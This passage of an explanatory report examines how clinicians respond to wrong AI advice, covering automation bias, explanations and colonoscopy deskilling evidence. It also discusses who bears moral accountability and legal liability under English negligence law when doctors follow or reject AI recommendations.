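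Gaube and colleagues also describe two kinds of doctor, whom they call critical and susceptible performers. Each radiologist saw two cases with wrong advice, and 28% got both cases right while 28% got both wrong. Two cases per radiologist is weak evidence that the types exist. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, about a quarter would get both right and a quarter would get both wrong by luck alone. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would be susceptible.

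The label made no difference, which suggests that much of what looks like deference to machines is anchoring, which a colleague's opinion can also cause. Gaube and colleagues note, though, that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software can show its answer first.

### Workload, inexperience and a good track record

Inexperienced readers did worst in the mammogram experiment, and physicians with less training in chest X-rays did worse than radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. Yet less experienced doctors often have the most to gain from AI advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a list of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Much of that improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

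AHRQ says that time pressure and heavy workload encourage automation bias. It notes the irony that hospitals often bring in AI to reduce the mental effort of a task, and clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing the output less carefully. However, the hurried breast specialists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed mostly dismissed the software's marks. Busy clinicians probably do whatever is quicker, and when the AI gives a finished recommendation, that usually means accepting it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that users defer more as the output becomes harder to verify.

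A good track record has a similar effect, for reasons that are partly sensible. If a check takes five minutes and always reveals any error, a clinician using a system that is wrong once in ten cases will find one error per 50 minutes of checking, on average. If the system is wrong once in a thousand cases, finding each error takes more than 83 hours. A clinician who then stops checking may be using the time well or may be complacent, depending on how bad the rare error is and whether anyone else would catch it.

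### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give wrong advice in fluent, confident prose, and doctors can choose when to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how physicians use such advice, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six.

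The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the second group was right in about 62% of those cases, which would mean the doctors resisted or avoided many of the errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

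Training evidently didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether training helped at all. The trial also had no group without AI, so, like the earlier experiments, it compared only good advice with bad.

ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones make fewer diagnostic mistakes, so the trial is weaker evidence of how often doctors will receive wrong advice. The finding about how doctors respond to wrong advice is less affected. Newer models may even make doctors more likely to miss the remaining errors, because people who use a model that is nearly always right get less practice in spotting errors and have more reason to stop looking.

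### Whether explanations help

Explaining an AI system's advice is a safeguard only if it makes doctors less willing to follow wrong advice. It should do this if doctors follow wrong advice because they cannot see where it came from. However, an explanation that makes all advice more convincing will improve results when the system is right and worsen them when it is wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map showing which parts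 of the chest X-ray had influenced the prediction.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered this by about 11 percentage points, or about 9 when shown with the heat map. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance. An unbiased model raised accuracy by about 3 points without explanations and 4 with them.

Heat maps may be a poor test of explanation in general. They show which parts of an image the software used as evidence, but not why that evidence supports the diagnosis. A clinician can see a highlighted patch of lung without learning that the patient's age determined the diagnosis. Sánchez adds that many such explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, that small changes in the input can alter them, and that two methods may give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

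A language model can explain its reasons in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared several formats for these explanations in radiology. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning, which also helped them judge when to rely on the model. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists every day. One plausible reason is that a radiologist can check a step such as "there is fluid at the base of the left lung" against the image, while a list only offers names. Explanations might then help to the extent that they give the doctor something to check. But checking each step takes time, and a doctor who does so is already starting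 to form an independent opinion.

### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

The doctor discussed so far could have judged the case but did not. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this ability cannot be taken for granted. She wrote about process plants and aircraft, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails.

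Bainbridge argued that taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice, so an operator who has only been watching may be least competent when most needed. She also argued that people cannot watch a screen attentively for long if almost nothing happens on it. And if designers installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot reliably tell whether those decisions are right, only whether they look acceptable. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

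Clinicians with an advisory system are in a better position than her operators, since they still see the patient and place the order. Her argument therefore applies only to the part of the work that the system takes over. An intensive care doctor who accepts suggested doses still practises examining patients and inserting lines, but gets less practice at working out doses.

The best-known medical evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where software can draw a box on the video around a possible polyp as the doctor withdraws the camera from the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done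 without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later examinations.

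The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

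Other details in the results add to the doubt. The fall was steep among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, but small and statistically insignificant among the 14 men. It was also largest at the centre that had started with the highest rate, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall there may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Advanced adenomas matter more for the patient, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

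A change of habit would still be a problem. In letters about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, other gastroenterologists cited evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the image when the software is on, as if they were waiting for a box to appear. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in another letter that doctors may be shifting their attention elsewhere, perhaps to exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills lapse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

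A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, that final share was no different from the starting one.

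For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different things. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days when they were measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but wear off once doctors stop using the software. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret, because they were gaining experience for about two years, which could hide a loss, and some performed very few examinations in the last phase.

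Other observations count against a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software arrived, and improved faster among doctors who were already good at it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, although the study included only six people. The evidence is therefore mixed even for colonoscopy, and it has little bearing on diagnosis or dosing, where nobody seems to have measured unaided skill before and after years of AI use.

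If deskilling does occur, clinicians who accept advice unchecked for long enough lose the ability to judge independently, so their earlier choices limit their later ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system is right in 900. If the clinician's unaided score has slipped from 850 to 750, and their errors are still independent, the two now disagree about 300 patients instead of 220, and the system is right in 225 of those. To do better than the system alone, the clinician must now settle more than 75% of the disagreements correctly, compared with 61% before. Deferring therefore looks more reasonable as the clinician's skill declines, and each deferral further reduces their practice.

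The advice would also appear more useful than before. Doctors in the Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived. Afterwards, over the same months, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appeared to help even though both rates were lower than the original one. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have exaggerated the value of AI for this reason. Premise 2 could then fail because the clinician's opinion has got worse, leaving the advice a great deal to add.

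## Who is morally accountable when the clinician follows the advice

According to premise 4, blind acceptance weakens the control and epistemic conditions, which require a person to have controlled an action and sufficiently understood it. A clinician who accepts advice blindly may therefore be less accountable for the result, depending on why they lacked control or understanding.

### A wrong dose of fluid

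Suppose a man with sepsis arrives in intensive care from the emergency department, where staff gave him two litres of fluid and recorded it only on paper. His electronic record therefore understates how much fluid he has had. An advisory system like the AI Clinician suggests a large dose of fluid, and the doctor on duty orders it without examining him. Fluid builds up in his lungs and he needs a ventilator.

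The doctor controlled the order, since she could have given less fluid or examined the patient first. She also knew that too much fluid can flood the lungs, so she had both the control and the knowledge needed to be accountable for the final choice. She had much less control over how the data were interpreted, because the developers had chosen the 48 figures the software would use and she could not change how it combined them. She did not know that the fluid balance figure was wrong, or how far the suggested dose depended on it. Doctors also disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so a doctor may not recognise an excessive dose.

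Ignorance excuses people unless it comes from negligence. If the man's legs were visibly swollen, a two-minute examination would have warned the doctor against giving the fluid, and she is to blame for not knowing. Leaving the software to interpret his record did not prevent her from examining him. If the swelling had not yet appeared, a careful colleague would have examined him, found nothing and given the same dose. The doctor was still careless not to examine him, but it is hard to blame her for his needing a ventilator. If the swelling was there but she was looking after 30 patients alone because the hospital had counted on the software to save time, much of the blame belongs to whoever decided on the staffing.

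Premise 4 is true, but it does not show that blind acceptance always makes doctors less accountable. A doctor who could easily have checked the advice and chose not to is fully accountable, and probably deserves more blame than one who examined the patient and misread the signs. A doctor is less accountable when they could not reasonably have found the error. Advisory AI is likely to make such cases more common, because hospitals have most reason to buy software that processes more data than a doctor can check.

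### Blaming nobody, or blaming the nearest person

One view is that nobody is responsible for some of the errors clinicians make by following AI advice. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that the operator of an ordinary machine has control over it because the manufacturer's manual describes how it will behave. The operator is therefore responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. But a machine that keeps learning while in use can do things that neither of them could have predicted. Neither has enough control to be blamed justly, and Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

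One of his examples is software that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. In a footnote, he considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He replied that if every machine could have such an expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He wrote this 16 years before Habli and colleagues, and it is very close to the first horn of the dilemma, in which clinicians form their own opinion and the advice adds little.

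A responsibility gap is harder to find in the sepsis case. The AI Clinician's developers worked out its dosing rule from past records before anyone used it, and a doctor orders every dose. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, distinguishes a true gap, where nobody is responsible, from the "problem of many hands", where several people are responsible but it is hard to say how responsible each one is. Its example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the cargo was unstable. Several people also contributed to the harm to the man with sepsis, including the emergency staff who used paper and the developers who relied on the electronic record.

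Even when many people share responsibility, there can still be something like a gap, because if each made only a small, understandable mistake, the blame they deserve may fall far short of the harm. Matthias points out that society already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. Those funds can pay for the man's care, but they don't give him an explanation.

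Other writers worry that people will blame the clinician too readily. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Like the crumple zone that protects a car's passengers, this person protects the technology and its makers. It is the moral counterpart of a liability sink. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, apply the term to clinicians using software whose makers insist that it only informs decisions. These companies warn clinicians to check the output because it may be wrong, but also market the software as able to find things that clinicians can't. Clinicians are at fault if they follow a wrong recommendation or reject a right one, but nothing on the screen shows them whether a recommendation is right.

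However, clinicians often have other ways to tell whether the advice is wrong. In one version of the sepsis case, the doctor only had to look at the man's legs, and radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment reached the right diagnosis in half of the cases with wrong advice. Smith and colleagues accept that it is fair to blame a clinician who follows a glaringly dangerous recommendation. They also accept that their argument would be weaker if clinicians could properly understand the software, but they doubt this will happen. The term "moral crumple zone" suits a doctor blamed for an error that no examination would have revealed, but it is a poor description of one who didn't bother to examine the patient.

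### Choosing to rely on the system

A simple reply to both views is that choosing to rely on the system is itself an action by the doctor. A doctor who trusts an unreliable colleague is accountable for that decision, and the same seems true of a doctor who trusts unreliable software. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a paper on the ethics of AI-assisted care, argues that clinicians cannot transfer their accountability to a tool that has no capacity for ethical judgement. The paper is surely right that accountability cannot pass to the software, but some of it could still belong to the people who made or bought the software.

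A doctor's choice may also be less free than it looks. Smith and colleagues imagine a case in which a national health body endorses a system, a hospital buys it, an insurer expects doctors to use it and a patient asks for it. The doctor can still refuse, but only by going against all four.

Doctors rarely decide afresh for each patient whether to rely on an AI system. They form a habit, and two doctors with the same habit are equally careful even if only one of them treats a patient whose record is wrong. It therefore seems fairer to judge doctors by whether their habit was reasonable, given what was known about the system, than by what happened to the patient.

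On this approach, a doctor can defend following the advice if she had good reason to rely on it. Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that a user can be justified in believing an opaque system's output if there are good indicators that the system is reliable. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) notes that no one has to see inside the system to use these indicators. A doctor who relies on them is like one who acts on a potassium result. If the family asks why she followed a recommendation that turned out to be wrong, she can tell them how often the system errs with similar patients, who monitors it, and why nothing at the bedside suggested a mistake. She understands the risk she took, though not how the system reached its recommendation. She is still accountable, because the family can fairly ask her for reasons and she can give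 them, but she may not deserve blame.

*Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations*, a position statement from the Society of General Internal Medicine, sets a similar standard for generative AI. It says physicians should not become "AI supervisors" who look for errors in the output, and compares physicians to airline pilots, who should not have to question their GPS when they make a flight plan. This is a goal for designers, and the statement says that generative AI still makes serious errors. The defence also would not help the doctor in the sepsis case if she had used the AI Clinician, because no published trial supports its doses.

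Pozzi and colleagues object that doctors need to be able to reconstruct the reasons for a patient's treatment, and that a good success rate does not provide them. But some focus group participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* pointed out that doctors can't always explain their unaided judgements either.

Accountability is harder to assign when doctors are right to rely on a system, because its errors can leave no clinician to blame. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors reasonably follow 5,000 of its recommendations, about 50 patients will get the wrong treatment. But somebody decided that a 1% error rate was acceptable, and that person or committee should have to justify the decision to those 50 patients.

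### Sharing accountability with developers and hospitals

Habli and colleagues proposed sharing accountability with developers and safety engineers, and Smith and colleagues explain why software companies can meet the usual conditions for accountability. A company is free not to sell the system, and it designs the system to influence treatment. It can foresee that some recommendations will be harmful and that some clinicians will accept them, which is enough even if it can't foresee the particular error. Warning clinicians to check everything removes only part of the company's responsibility, because it knows they will sometimes fail to do so.

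Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which its developers never put into clinical use. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because the hospitals in the data had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A clinician who trusted the rating might have sent such a patient home. Smith and colleagues would hold both the clinician and the company responsible, because the clinician should have known that patients with asthma need urgent care and the company should have caught the error.

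Responsibility for the overdose in the sepsis case can be divided in the same way, by what each party controlled and could have found out.

| Party | What they controlled | What they could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The order, and whether to examine the patient | That he was overloaded, if he had visible signs |
| Developers | Which data the software used and what appeared on the screen | That fluid records are often incomplete |
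| Safety engineers | Which failures they looked for | That a busy doctor might accept an excessive dose |
| Hospital | Staffing, record-keeping and the decision to use the system | That fluids given in the emergency department were missing from the electronic record |

The main objection is that sharing accountability may dilute it until nobody feels obliged to answer for a mistake. Smith and colleagues admit it would be nearly impossible to trace a bad recommendation to one programmer. They would therefore treat the company as a single responsible group, and decide each party's share after an incident using criteria that all parties had agreed on beforehand. Companies and hospitals would have reasons to argue over those criteria.

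Habli and colleagues conclude that none of the parties, including the developers and engineers, robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral responsibility, and several weak cases for holding someone responsible do not necessarily add up to a strong one. They therefore want to update the idea of moral responsibility, and to agree before a system enters use how much loss of control and understanding is acceptable. The table gives some reason to be less pessimistic, because each party in it can answer for part of the overdose under the traditional conditions, though none can answer for all of it.

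### When the clinician and the system disagree

The doctor in the sepsis case had no opinion of her own when she followed the advice. A doctor who disagrees with the advice is in a harder position, because she has a reason to doubt whatever she does next. Pozzi and colleagues discuss a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in one of the lung's minor arteries, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. They imagine a system that recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. Their fictional doctor, Dr Parker, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which option is right.

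The clinician could defer to the system as a rule. Pozzi and colleagues cite Bjerring and Busch, who argued in 2021 that doctors have an intellectual duty to adopt a superior system's conclusions, although they worried that this would conflict with patient-centred medicine. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* goes further, arguing, according to Medical Economics, that where AI consistently outperforms humans, it also outperforms humans and AI working together. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* lists a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company among the essay's authors, so some of them may have a commercial interest in its conclusion.

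Deferring improved the clinician's score in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, but that example assumed that every question had a right answer. Pozzi and colleagues point out that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations, which also depend on how people weigh the risks. And if Dr Parker deferred and the patient bled, she would have to explain why she gave a drug she thought unwise.

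A rule that clinicians overrule the system whenever they disagree with it would make it clear who decided. The World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and the EU's AI Act all call for humans to be able to override AI systems. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidance does not say when clinicians should do so. They add that overruling can do harm, though their example is a 2015 rollercoaster crash because they found few documented cases in medicine. Under such a rule, the system would also never change a decision. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* warns that clinicians who are solely accountable for harm may behave in a similar way, following AI only when it matches their own judgement and the standard protocol. Holding the clinician solely accountable could therefore lead to the first side of the dilemma,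 in which clinicians rely on their own judgement and gain little from the AI.

Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that a second doctor should give an opinion whenever the first doctor's diagnosis conflicts with the system's. Unlike software, a second doctor can share responsibility for the decision. But a lung clot may need treatment before a second doctor is free, and that doctor might recommend a third option. The rule also doesn't catch mistakes that the first doctor and the system share. In the version of the earlier example where both get the same 60 patients wrong, the hospital would need a second doctor for 130 of the 1,000 patients and would still miss those 60. Agreement may even make the first doctor more confident in the mistake, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation".

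Pozzi and colleagues argue that no single rule fits every disagreement between clinician and AI, because the right response depends on what the disagreement is about and what role the AI has. Dr Parker may have evidence that the system lacks, such as that the patient looks stable and has had bad experiences with anticoagulants. Dr Parker and the system may also have the same evidence but weigh the history of bleeding differently. Or the disagreement may be about values. Both options are cautious, since the drug guards against the clot and withholding it guards against bleeding, and the patient may care more about one danger than the other. The AI's role matters because a few systems, such as those that detect diabetic eye disease, can give a final answer, while most recommendations are one piece of evidence among several.

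Their argument fits Dr Parker's case well, but it offers little help to a doctor who has to decide quickly. They suggest Dr Parker might compromise with a short course of anticoagulant, but this isn't necessarily safer, because the patient would run some risk of bleeding and might still have too little protection against the clot. They also advise against any standard protocol.

Still, their distinctions suggest a rough guide. A doctor who knows something important that the system doesn't should usually trust her own judgement. If both have the same evidence and the system has the better record on that task, she should lean towards the system or, if there is time, ask a colleague. If they differ over which risk matters more, she should ask the patient. In each case she could later give the family a reason for her decision.

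### An almost superhuman standard

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that health systems expect too much of doctors in deciding when to rely on AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* quotes Myers, a business school professor, on the "immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Doctors must avoid both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. They often can't tell when or why a system is wrong, and working it out takes effort that can add to burnout.

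The example of 1,000 patients shows how demanding this standard is. In each of the 220 disagreements, either the doctor or the system was right, so every wrong choice looks avoidable afterwards. But a doctor who knew only the two answers could do no better than follow the system every time, and would still be wrong 85 times. It would be unfair to blame her for each of those mistakes just because the right answer had been available.

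Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want healthcare organisations to share the work of evaluating AI advice. Organisations would give doctors checklists and guidelines, track patient outcomes, and tell doctors where the advice had worked well or badly. Doctors would also practise with AI in simulations, where mistakes harm nobody.

Tracking outcomes is probably the most useful of these proposals, because a hospital can notice patterns of error that individual doctors miss, as they did with the Epic Sepsis Model. It is then fair to ask the hospital why it kept a system in use or failed to tell doctors about a weakness. The case for training is less certain, since flawed advice still misled trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Checklists could use up the time the software was supposed to save.

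### What patients and clinicians expect

In interview studies, patients mostly want a doctor to answer for errors. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) draws on 15 focus groups with 87 patients, none of whom reported any experience of AI in their own care. The patients expected their clinicians to protect them from AI's mistakes and to remain responsible for their treatment. One said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool."

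*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 16 patients and 11 physicians at a Belgian hospital. One patient insisted that "there has to be a physician behind it", and patients were more forgiving of physicians' errors than of AI errors. They also stressed that a physician is an identifiable person who can explain what happened. The physicians accepted that responsibility would stay with them but pointed out that they don't control how the systems work.

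Hospital staff seem to want clinicians to be responsible for outcomes and others to share some of that responsibility. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 people at one NHS trust. Of these, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share accountability, so at least 11 must have held both views. The sample included only six doctors and two nurses, so it is weak evidence of what bedside clinicians think. One of the doctors, who signs the treatment orders, asked "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" when the advice is wrong. According to an administrator, the trust already logs each AI recommendation and whether staff follow it, and investigates both the software and its users if errors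 recur. This resembles the system that Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers propose.

These studies are small and show what people expect, which may differ from what is fair. But if blame is a social practice, as Habli and colleagues believe, expectations matter. Patients can reasonably want one doctor to explain what went wrong, even if several parties share the blame. That doctor will need information from the hospital and the developers, because she can't explain a software error she has no means of investigating. A radiologist in the Belgian study wanted developers to take responsibility, saying the software would not be worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything and remain responsible.

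## Legal liability for following or rejecting the advice

In England and the United States, a patient who seeks compensation for harm usually has to prove negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the standard of care the law requires (a breach), and that the breach caused the harm. Doctors automatically owe their patients a duty of care, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

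### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, to decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. In a later case, Bolitho, the House of Lords added that those doctors' opinion must be logically defensible, so a doctor cannot escape liability just by finding colleagues who would have done the same.

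| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Rarely any claim, because the patient gets the right treatment | Would a responsible body of doctors have rejected it? Would following it have prevented the harm? |
| **The advice is wrong** | Would a responsible body of doctors have relied on it? Would a proper check have prevented the harm? | Rarely any claim over the advice, though the doctor's own choice may also be wrong |

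In *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, a guide to AI in healthcare, the law firm Browne Jacobson expects that if a doctor follows wrong advice, courts will consider whether relying on the AI was logical and had the support of responsible medical opinion. A doctor with good evidence that the system is accurate has much the same defence as one who acts on a potassium result. This defence would be weak for a doctor who followed the AI Clinician, because no published trial supports its doses.

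In the earlier sepsis case, the doctor is probably liable if the man's legs were visibly swollen, since a responsible doctor would have examined him and given less fluid. If the swelling had not yet appeared, her failure to examine him may still be a breach, but it did not cause the harm, so the claim against her fails.

A doctor who rejects correct advice faces the same test. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, so one who overrules a suggested dose can probably find responsible colleagues who would have done the same. A radiologist who overrules a correct flag for a bleed has a weaker defence, because the bleed was on the scan and the court will ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it.

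English courts have decided hardly any cases about AI, so lawyers rely on a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group under Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind judges, but they have often cited the group's earlier ones. The taskforce concluded that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI.

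The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of professional negligence leaves doctors with no obviously safe option. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which applies the taskforce's statement to medicine, warns that doctors may be found negligent if they do not understand a tool well enough or fail to oversee its output. But they may also be negligent for not using AI. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the taskforce's example is a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. Clyde & Co admit that liability for not using AI fits awkwardly with the demand for human oversight when the system is more accurate than the doctor.

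Causation may be harder to prove than breach. If a doctor misused a system, the patient must show what would probably have happened with proper use, and it may be impossible to reproduce what the system would have recommended. The taskforce suggests that experts could rerun the prompts with variations, but this will work only if the hospital has kept the inputs and can still run the same version of the software. English courts sometimes relax the usual test when several parties each contributed to one injury, and the taskforce sees no reason they could not do so for AI. That might help the man with sepsis, since the emergency staff, the hospital and the developers may all have contributed to the overdose.

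### Suing the doctor, the hospital or the developer

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for an employee's negligence if it is closely connected with the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Patients therefore rarely need to worry about whether the doctor can pay, but they still have to prove that the doctor was negligent. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital can be vicariously liable for staff who misuse AI but not for the AI itself, because software is not a legal person and cannot be negligent.

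Lawton and colleagues explain why it is easier for a patient to sue the doctor than the developer, even though the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so the patient need not prove carelessness. To succeed against the developer, the patient must find the defect and prove that it caused the harm, which requires expensive experts when the system is opaque and connected to other systems. Courts also judge whether a product was defective at the time of supply, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. Producers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the day.

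Software may not count as a product under the Act, which Parliament passed with physical goods in mind. Clyde & Co think that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify but that a chatbot probably would not. An algorithm built into a scanner could therefore be covered even if the same algorithm, downloaded by the hospital, is not.

The patient can instead sue the developer for negligence, but has to prove carelessness by people who never met the patient and did their work long before the injury. The doctor made the last decision before the harm, and a medical expert can judge it from the patient's notes. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee, so doctors who consult a general chatbot may be especially exposed to liability.

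A doctor or hospital that has to pay damages can try to recover some of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But Lawton and colleagues point out that they would have to prove the developer is also liable, a difficulty the patient avoided by suing the doctor. The developer's contract may also rule out such claims.

### The liability sink

Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians could become "liability sinks", drawing in liability as a heat sink draws unwanted heat from a machine. Clinicians are at risk because they are the easiest people to sue, even though they have little control over the system. NHS guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it.

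Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician's liability with that of a driver using driver assistance. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software handed back control less than a second before the first impact, too late for anyone to react, but in Britain the driver would probably still be liable. The researchers also worry about the effect of errors on clinicians, who can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress after serious mistakes. Many recover, partly by learning from what went wrong, but they can learn little from an unexplained software error, except perhaps to stop trusting the AI. Lawton and colleagues warn that many clinicians may refuse the risk and switch the AI off.

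The argument about incentives is persuasive, but Lawton and colleagues wrote about how the law was likely to work and had no court cases in which a clinician had absorbed liability in this way. The Bolam test should also protect clinicians from the worst of what they fear, because a doctor who reasonably relied on the system has not breached the duty of care. Clyde & Co expect defendants to argue this. If they succeed, the doctor is not a liability sink. The patient would then have to pursue the developer under a product law that may not cover software, so a rule that is fair to the doctor could leave the patient with nobody to sue.

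The hospital's own duty to treat its patients safely may fill that gap. Lawyers call this duty non-delegable because the hospital cannot pass it on to a supplier. The taskforce added it to the final version of its statement, more than two years after Lawton and colleagues published their argument. Mishcon de Reya take the duty to mean that a hospital is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Clyde & Co agree that an NHS trust probably can't defend itself by blaming the tool, but they do not say whether the trust would still be liable if the clinician had reasonably relied on a wrong output. A court will probably have to settle whether a hospital is liable when nobody there was careless.

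For doctors employed by the NHS, "absorbing liability" mostly means that a court finds them at fault, not that they pay damages. The finding can still harm their health and career. Doctors in private practice have more to lose financially because they buy their own insurance or indemnity. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to share the cost through a common insurance scheme. The scheme would compensate patients, but would not by itself stop courts from focusing on the clinician.

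### The Alabama case

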